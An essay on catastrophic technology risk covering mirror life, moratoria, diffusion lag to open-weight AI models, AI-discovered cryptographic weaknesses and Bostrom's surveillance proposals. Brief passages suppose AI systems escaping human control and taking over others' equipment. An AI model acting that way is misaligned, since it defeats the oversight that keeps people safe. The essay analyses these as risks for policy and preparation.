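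The Berkeley research is convincing about activities that people repeat thousands of times, because crews can learn from small errors, but they get no such practice before the first trial of a new technology. Perrow's two properties explain why accidents happen but not how far the damage spreads. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, and the reactor next to it later ran for decades. An accident can usually threaten civilisation only if the harm keeps spreading after the original failure is over.

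### Errors that copy themselves

A chemical spill gets weaker as it spreads, but a living organism can multiply after it escapes. If a population doubles every day, one cell has about a trillion descendants after 40 days, and a leak of 1,000 cells would reach the same number only ten days sooner. Preventing 99.9 per cent of a leak therefore removes nearly all the harm from a toxic chemical, but may only briefly delay the harm from an organism that thrives after escaping.

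Most organisms that escape from a laboratory die out, but those that establish themselves can be impossible to remove. In 1935 Australian scientists released a few thousand cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but they poisoned native predators, and there are now probably more than 200 million of them. The scientists could have postponed the release for ten years at modest cost, but nobody has been able to reverse it in the ninety years since.

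### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but two scientists who have studied the danger write in Think Global Health that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

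Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned against trying to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and infect people, animals and plants. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create such organisms.

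The history of mirror life resembles how a Type-0 vulnerability would look to the people developing the technology. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the book *Regenesis*, by Ed Regis and George Church, presented mirror life as a safely separate system that would not affect ordinary organisms. This separateness also makes it dangerous, because an organism that nothing else can eat or infect has few enemies. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts that the foundation awarded three million dollars that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", and that some of the recipients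 later signed the warning about mirror life.

A few people had raised concerns about mirror life since the 1990s, but nobody had studied them thoroughly. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the scientists' technical report concluded that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. After this warning, anyone who builds a mirror bacterium can't blame bad luck alone, and whether someone does so depends largely on coordination.

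### How strong is the dissent?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics should still work, and he expects chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He considers drug-resistant germs a much greater danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says he expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones and survive poorly.

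Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, agree that mammals would have some defence against mirror organisms. The anthrax bacterium, for instance, has a coat made of mirror amino acids, and the body can make antibodies against it. But they think an important part of the immune response to mirror organisms would probably fail, and they oppose making them.

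These objections make the worst case less likely but don't rule it out. Antibiotics could save many patients, but nobody can give them to every wild animal and forest. Ellington's point about competition is more important, because a bacterium that can't survive outdoors can't invade ecosystems. But Adamala and colleagues argue that some mirror bacteria could find enough nutrients that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators could make up for their disadvantages. Nobody can test this directly, because no mirror bacterium exists.

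The formula for flawed arguments applies here too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the critics are right and mirror bacteria are harmless, but that if they are wrong, one escape in a hundred leads to global disaster. Each escape would still carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster. The benefits look small by comparison. The main proposed use is to produce mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can make those molecules without any living mirror organism. Caution is therefore unusually easy to justify here, and would be much harder to justify for a technology that promised cheap energy or a cure for cancer.

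### Before the first trial

Independent review has to come before the work begins, because nobody can learn from an accident that can't be undone. Imperiale and Casadevall propose asking whether a dangerous experiment addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether the risks can be minimised. They find that most mirror molecules largely meet these criteria, but mirror organisms don't. Ord and colleagues recommend splitting reviewers into a blue team that assesses the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show that the project is dangerous, and having each team criticise the other's work. The red team should include people from outside the field. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, found the gap in the Brookhaven argument by thinking about observers rather than particles.

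Staged tests work when a small trial reliably shows what a large one would do. They can mislead when the danger begins only above some threshold, as it might have with atmospheric ignition. With mirror life, the last stage would be creating the organism, which is itself the hazard. A British government expert meeting noted that "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being", according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Researchers can still safely test how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules and which antibiotics would be likely to work.

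Containment reduces the chance of a leak, but the remaining risk accumulates across laboratories and years. If each laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak per year, ten laboratories have a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak in 50 years. Scientists could also make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone could remove it fairly easily once the organism existed. They therefore want funders and regulators to stop the work well before anyone creates a living mirror cell.

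A moratorium gives scientists time to find out whether a danger is real, and they can lift it if it isn't. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. Governments later relaxed those rules as the work proved less dangerous than many had feared. The pause was much easier to keep because few laboratories could do such experiments at the time, and most depended on public funding.

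Scientists disagree about where a moratorium on mirror life should begin. Some would forbid making a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, while others consider it a useful tool that is still far from a living organism. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the 2024 warning, argues in BBC Science Focus against drawing the line just before the final step, because even a small violation would then be dangerous. But an earlier line would rule out more useful research. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules, and others consider a broad moratorium premature.

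Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. Germany's commission on biological safety endorsed its recommendations in September 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. WHO sees few benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophe in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. But in July 2026, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still proposals.

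### Why one cautious laboratory is not enough

Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

If the most careful laboratory withdraws, the chance falls only to 62 per cent. The most optimistic laboratory effectively makes the decision, a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have called the unilateralist's curse. If the 20 laboratories agreed to proceed only with a majority in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than one in a billion. The improvement would be much smaller in practice, because scientists read the same papers and share blind spots, but a joint decision would still prevent one unusually confident group from deciding for everyone. The immunologist Ruslan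 Medzhitov, another author of the warning, told the immunologists' association AAI (2025) that "Everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

The number of laboratories is also likely to grow, and as tools get cheaper, more groups could attempt mirror life, including some that want to cause harm. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, along with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. Commitments by funders could be particularly useful while the work remains expensive, because a scientist who disagrees with the code would still need outside funding, though a private company with its own money would not. The synthetic biologist John Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to keep mirror life safely contained. Even if that company kept its promise, competitors would learn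 from its success that the organism can be built, and they might be less careful.

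## How fast and in what order technologies spread

Most technologies spread without a moratorium to give people time to prepare for their dangers. Governments, large companies and well-funded laboratories usually get a new capability first, and small groups get it once it has become cheaper and easier to use. The time between the two is called the diffusion lag. It has lasted more than eighty years so far for nuclear weapons and is a few months for some AI capabilities.

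A capability is more dangerous if it reaches small groups before protection is in place. Suppose people see a danger coming F years before anyone has the capability and start work on protection at once. Small groups get the capability L years after its first users, and the protection takes D years to develop and install. The period in which small groups have the capability and everyone else is unprotected then lasts

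D − (F + L)

years, or no time at all if this is zero or less. If protection takes three years, the warning comes one year ahead and the lag is six months, people are exposed for a year and a half. If the lag were two years instead, the same protection would be ready in time.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why governments tend to miss the best moment to act, a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

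CFCs show both halves of the dilemma. While manufacturers could still easily have chosen a different refrigerant, nobody knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. By the time chemists worked it out, people all over the world owned refrigerators and spray cans that contained CFCs.

Suppose that over ten years the chance that a government understands a danger rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent, while the chance that a new rule would still work falls steadily from 100 per cent to 0. If the government acts after two years, its chance of success is 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8). After five years it is 25 per cent, and after eight years it is 16 per cent. If the government learns twice as fast, it understands the danger fully after five years, and its best chance of success doubles to 50 per cent.

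Collingridge thought that staying able to change course mattered more than forecasting, and advised choosing technologies that are easy to change or reverse later. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can still change or withdraw it, but loses that ability once it releases the weights. Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms become clear only after it is hard to control, doesn't always hold. Governments learned about the harm from CFCs very late and still phased them out.

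### Protection before danger

To address the problem of timing, Bostrom proposes the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against threats to humanity's survival. He doesn't want to stop technological development altogether. That would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

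Ideally, protection against a dangerous technology arrives before the technology does. If it can't, Bostrom wants the gap to be as short as possible, so that other measures or luck can prevent a catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose a tool for designing pathogens would become available to small groups in 2040, good protection would arrive in 2045, and each year in between would carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk would be about 10 per cent. Delaying the tool by two years and bringing the protection forward by two would cut the risk to 2 per cent, even though both technologies would still arrive.

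Bostrom finds some applications of this principle fairly obvious. He would speed up technologies for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes, and he advises researchers to think carefully before speeding up work on DNA synthesis machines. But applying the principle only gains time, so it can't solve a vulnerability that lasts because protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or because attack keeps the advantage even when both technologies are mature.

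It also requires people to know something about a technology before it exists. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, where drawing a ball represents inventing a technology, this is possible only because he added textures that hint at how dangerous a ball is before it is drawn.

### Can anyone map the urn?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats invention as too random. He would rather identify the black balls in Bostrom's urn, the most dangerous technologies, and leave them there. Strategy games often have a "tech tree" that shows what a player must discover before each new invention. Ćirković wants researchers to draw one for real technologies, including those that nobody has built but that known physics allows, and to mark the dangerous branches. They could combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations, using scoring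 methods that allow for vague or conflicting judgements. He compares the result to the mental picture of an engine held by a car mechanic, who can't describe every part but knows how the parts connect and which ones tend to fail.

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is far too complex to map. A technology that nobody has predicted probably has weak links to existing knowledge, so a map drawn from that knowledge would miss it. The worst danger might also work through society, for example by distorting public debate around the world, and such effects are harder to predict than an explosion. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on the sceptics because confident claims of impossibility have often been wrong. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris.

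These examples weaken his case as much as they support it. Wright helped invent the aeroplane and still couldn't foresee what it would do, and mapping future technologies depends on this kind of foresight. A mechanic has also seen hundreds of broken cars, while nobody has seen a technology destroy a civilisation. But an incomplete map can still be useful. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria used ordinary biology to identify one dangerous branch perhaps ten to thirty years ahead. A detailed public map would also create a risk, because attackers could use it to choose which branches to explore.

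Researchers also need to be able to avoid the dangerous branches without giving up the useful ones. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that they could, in a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely entangled for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs." He expected military secrecy to work for perhaps five years, and any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to disappear within ten. Clancy, an economist, answers that a delay of several years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

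### Would faster science be safer?

If people can't separate good technologies from bad ones, they might do better to speed up all of them. Clancy gives an argument for this in an appendix. New technologies usually need a lot of money and many skilled people. Since most people don't want to harm others, groups that want to cause harm tend to be small and have to use older technology. Unlike a terrorist, a vaccine developer can recruit openly and ask experts around the world for advice.

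Let A be the number of technological capabilities available to large organisations in a given year, and suppose it grows at a rate g. Small groups get each capability T years later, so they have

a = A / (1 + g)^T

A share s of all capabilities is safe and a share o is offensive. Clancy assumes that large organisations defend and only small groups attack, so the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is

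sA / (oa) = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

This rises with g, because faster growth puts large organisations further ahead during the T years that small groups have to wait.

AI could reduce that advantage. If it gives small groups a share x of the capabilities they lack, they have a + x(A − a), which equals (1 − x)a + xA. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by A gives

s / (o × [(1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x])

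The table shows the result for s = o and a lag of 20 years.

| Share of the gap that AI closes (x) | Growth of 3 per cent a year | Growth of 6 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Half | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When AI closes half the gap (x = 1/2), doubling the growth rate still helps, but much less. The ratio cannot exceed 2, however fast science advances.

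The model leaves out attacks by states, which have the newest technology. It also holds the lag T fixed, although whatever speeds up science may also help technologies spread. If growth doubled from 3 to 6 per cent and the lag fell from 20 years to 10, the ratio without help from AI would stay at about 1.8. Finally, the model counts capabilities as soon as they exist, so a vaccine counts fully before anyone has received a dose.

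The most serious omission is that a ratio does not measure absolute danger. The number of offensive capabilities that small groups have doubles about every 23 years when science grows by 3 per cent a year, and about every 12 years when it grows by 6 per cent. If one of those capabilities is a black ball, faster science brings it within reach sooner, and having many safe technologies helps only if one of them happens to stop it.

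Clancy's main model, which weighs the benefits of science against the risk of engineered pandemics, gives a more cautious answer. It uses forecasts from a tournament in which experts on such risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-term predictions, debated one another. From the experts' answers, Clancy derives a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent once the dangerous technology exists, roughly 140 times the superforecasters' figure. On the experts' numbers, an extra year of scientific progress does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of present global welfare, a threshold that rises to at least 20,000 years on the superforecasters' numbers.

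Better science might bring the danger sooner but also reduce it. Clancy calculates that a programme that advances science by a year would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2 per cent to lower the overall risk. An ordinary year of science cuts the risk of dying by only about 0.26 per cent.

The case for hurrying is stronger if the danger is temporary. By Clancy's estimate, the experts put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity at 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and at 0.13 per cent later in the century. If science causes that decline, faster progress would shorten the dangerous period. But the experts weren't asked why they expected the risk to fall.

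### Speeding up defence in general

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to accelerate technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because filtered air already slows the virus, cheap testers detect it in a room, and enough people wear masks or stay at home when a tester warns them.

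He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, because people who can't protect themselves tend to end up under the rule of whoever is strongest. He distrusts central control because governments can cause disasters too. He also opposes a general slowdown, since it would sacrifice large benefits and reward whoever cheated.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that governments would have to slow dangerous work as well as build good defences, because the defences could take decades and many people expected superintelligent AI within about six years. He accepts much of this. He would start by making people legally liable for damage done with AI, perhaps including the owners of any equipment an AI system takes over, to give them a reason to secure it.

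If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, while consumer devices would be unrestricted. This is a large exception for a programme that reflects distrust of central control, and the restriction would be ineffective if dangerous AI could run on consumer devices.

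Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Once rogue groups have advanced AI, they argue, defence has to work against every weapon of mass destruction, since threats of retaliation won't stop a suicidal attacker. If defence had a 90 per cent chance of holding against each of five such threats, it would have a 59 per cent chance of holding against all of them. They also expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but partial protection still saves lives in attacks too small to devastate civilisation.

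### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that controls on computing power can only briefly contain a fixed level of AI capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She reasons that reaching that level quickly gets cheaper once someone has done it. She compares trying to contain it permanently to controlling uranium in a world where bombs needed less and less of it, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

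She would treat the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help water and power operators improve their security, add AI tools to widely used defensive software, plan for recovery from a major attack, and stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also urged more work on adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

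Developers can lengthen this period by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, which increases L in the formula at the start of this section, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, which increases F. Buterin's general defences mostly reduce D, the time that protection takes, because people can install air filters before anyone has identified a pathogen. His approach is therefore more useful against surprises than Toner's, which makes better use of a forecast.

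Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived together. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no lag. She also thinks adaptation would work less well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with anything like that.

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones is already short. On hacking tasks, it was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute found in December that the lag was about the same. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks,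 though neither completed the hardest one.

Other measures give similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. In early December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

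If a hospital needs two years to replace its vulnerable equipment and the lag is six months, it needs a warning 18 months before the first model has the capability. Warnings have come much later than that. In late August 2026 more than 100 companies wrote that organisations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put that window at only months. Britain's cybersecurity agency later dated the rise in AI-driven attacks to September.

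### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic's work on cryptography is a recent example of a company trying to use its lead. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could publish the details because the attacks didn't affect any system in use.

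On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than experts had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping with such attacks.

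The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST chose the methods in those standards to resist future quantum computers, and they use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but moved the date to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The US government had already called on 2 December for a faster switch, and Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight large technology companies as supporters, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, also treated the findings as a reason to hurry, not as a sign of imminent collapse.

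This is close to the order that Bostrom recommends, but largely by luck. NIST began looking for new methods in 2016 because of quantum computers and published its first finished standards in 2024. Without that work, defenders would have had to invent replacements as well as install them. The cryptographer Matthew Green had commented in July that, because the switch was already under way, there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI broke the new methods too (quoted in Willison, 2026).

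Withholding the methods should delay attackers, but they now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Two companies made such discoveries within months, so others probably can. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag compare them with released models, and the unreleased models that made these discoveries may be further ahead. Even so, the first half of 2027 ends less than seven months after the announcement, about as long as the longer estimates of the lag. Anthropic and OpenAI may finish in time, but many organisations with older equipment probably won't.

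Secrecy also makes defence harder. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't decide which of its systems to replace first, and has to work through all of them. Telling one government first gave it time to protect its own networks, but that government also runs spy agencies that could exploit the weaknesses abroad. A faster switch can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. If the weaknesses affect encryption and not just digital signatures, anyone who stored those messages could read them after discovering the method.

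## Surveillance and global governance as general remedies

When AI systems found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, engineers were already replacing it for other reasons. The next dangerous discovery could come when no defence is being prepared, and whoever makes it could publish it immediately. Bostrom concludes that civilisation would need extremely effective preventive policing to survive some vulnerabilities and strong global governance to survive others. He argues that a general ability to survive them, whatever the technology, would require both.

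### The argument by elimination

Bostrom's hypothesis predicts devastation only if invention continues, people's motives stay as varied as they are now, and both policing and global governance stay limited. Changing any of these four conditions might prevent it. He dismisses a halt to all invention as unrealistic and ruinous, and expects changes in motives to protect people only partially. Such changes would help most with a Type-2a vulnerability, because only a few governments' motives would have to change. For example, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less frightening between two countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

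Bostrom then considers narrower measures and finds that each fails against some technologies. Secrecy has a poor record. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, yet in 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* published an account of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Scientists' public argument about whether to hold back some research on bird flu drew more attention to that research. He admits that this record is biased, since nobody would hear of a successfully suppressed discovery.

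Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are common household items, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Caution in one laboratory achieves little if less careful laboratories then do the same work. Risk assessment helps only if someone acts on it, and publishing an assessment can show attackers where to look.

This shows that no single measure works against every technology, but several together may be enough for most. If three independent measures each stop 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures in biology, such as tracking key equipment, checking customers and protecting whistleblowers, but warns that they cover only some dangers and perhaps only for a time. The case for a general remedy therefore depends on how likely some technology is to defeat all the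 narrower measures, as easy nukes would.

### Which vulnerability needs which remedy

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Essential | Essential if any state fails to police its own territory |
| Type-2a | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b | Rarely necessary, unless the harmful acts are hard to observe | Essential, to make every state do its part |
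| Type-0 | Little help | Useful only if someone suspects the danger in time |

To address a Type-2a vulnerability, a global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It could also keep some weapons itself, in case a state secretly built new ones. Better domestic surveillance might make matters worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

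Preventive policing works better when an attacker's preparations take longer, are more visible, and look less like innocent activity. To protect against a Type-1 vulnerability, it would have to be far more reliable than any policing today. Bostrom's figure of one willing attacker in a million would mean about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, police would have to stop all 8,000. With a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only a 45 per cent chance of stopping every one. At 99.999 per cent, the chance would be 92 per cent.

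A single country that did not monitor its citizens could undo the work of those that did. A country with 1 per cent of the world's population would have about 80 of the 8,000 attackers. If none of them were monitored and each had a one in ten chance of success, the chance that all 80 failed would be about one in 4,600. This is why Bostrom writes that a state which refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even if it is admirably governed in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

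That judgement applies to a world in which a single malicious act could kill billions. Bostrom also allows for "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent misuse almost perfectly, so a state that found a less intrusive method would not be delinquent. Other governments would still have to decide whether its method was good enough, and if they thought it wasn't, they would have a strong reason to demand access or intervene.

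### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could observe any cell. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, the police or a drone.

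Wearers could take the tag off only where other sensors could monitor them, which would include most buildings and vehicles. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide names and faces until an investigator needed them. Other people and AI systems would monitor the officers to prevent abuse. Encryption would not protect criminals, since the tag would record what they typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could use such a system.

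Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. People often quote the cost figure without that condition. Bostrom doesn't show his working or estimate when the cost might fall that far. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be $1.15 trillion a year, close to 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. That is 1.6 cents an hour per person to cover the device, data transmission, storage, analysis and staff. He thinks the system could save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

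False alarms could be a bigger problem than the price. If the software identified 99 per cent of the 8,000 attackers and wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require the software to wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000. In the Panopticon, most false alarms would end with a conversation, but this depends on how the authorities treat the software's warnings. According to leaked Chinese documents from 2017, a police data system in Xinjiang flagged about 24,000 people in one week, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps.

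Bostrom thinks societies might drift into something like the Panopticon as tracking becomes cheaper and more convenient, or that a terrifying attack might lead governments to build it in a hurry.

### Why build it before anyone needs it?

Bostrom doubts that there would be enough time to create a reliable worldwide system after a specific danger appears. In his example, a laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a popular blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have hours or days to respond. Creating the system would take years, and winning political support for it could take longer.

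International agreements are slow even when everyone accepts the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew they could destroy each other, and Bostrom calculates that nuclear weapons cost the world more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. A worse danger might make states take negotiations more seriously, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat or stay out.

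Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. A later government could still switch it on for its own purposes, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and could show each official only the information that official needs. He adds that building the system carefully in a calm period might prevent a much worse one from being built in a crisis.

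The standby proposal also has a practical difficulty. If the warning time is only hours, everyone must already own a working tag and be used to wearing it, and the software must have run on ordinary people long enough to show how often it makes mistakes. Such a system would be hard to distinguish from one in use, apart from the government's promise not to look at the data.

Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable. It supports only a narrow kind of policing, aimed at acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes, and a narrow kind of global governance, for failures of coordination that would end in devastation. He does not claim that the world is vulnerable, or that surveillance and global governance would be good on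 balance. He says that he left out most of the arguments against them because they are already well known, and that this doesn't make them weak.

### The state as a source of catastrophe

The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom, observes in a response also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom has consistently pointed out future problems that more governance could help with. Bostrom's critics point out that more governance could also cause problems.

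Bostrom himself names the main risk of global governance. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, its rule might be permanent, because no other country would be left to show that a different system worked better. A world government with total surveillance would face none of the foreign enemies, exiles and richer neighbours that past tyrannies faced, and it could detect any conspiracy at its first meeting.

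Maxwell Tabarrok, who argued that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, objects that strong states have come closer than anyone else to causing the devastation Bostrom fears. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. He argues that a global state would need to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and it would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also fail to solve problems that it had the power to solve, just as existing governments subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax them.

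The historical record supports his fear of states, but it comes from a period when hardly anyone else could kill millions. In a Type-1 vulnerability, that would no longer be true. Tabarrok answers that people could protect themselves with better vaccines or protective equipment, much as Buterin proposes. Bostrom's defenders reply that a technology that cheap protection could defeat would not be a Type-1 vulnerability. This is true by definition, but it also means that every good defence makes such vulnerabilities rarer by removing some technologies from the category.

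Bostrom's defenders also complain that Tabarrok attacks a plan Bostrom only analyses. Tabarrok points to the policy summary at the start of the paper, where Bostrom writes that for a general capacity to deal with inventions of this type, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom is describing there what a general capacity would require, without saying that anyone should create it. But he could have made the distinction much clearer, and even some of his defenders wish he had.

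Tabarrok's point about motives still holds after this correction. Bostrom writes that "effective" global governance would make the first-strike problem trivial, because it could forbid the attack. But if "effective" means that the institution reliably uses its power well, the hard part is creating such an institution, and he says little about how to do that.

### Who becomes an attacker, and who decides?

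Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, the "apocalyptic residual". He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and answers a message from another planet by inviting its inhabitants to invade. If Ćirković is right, more surveillance could create more attackers, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

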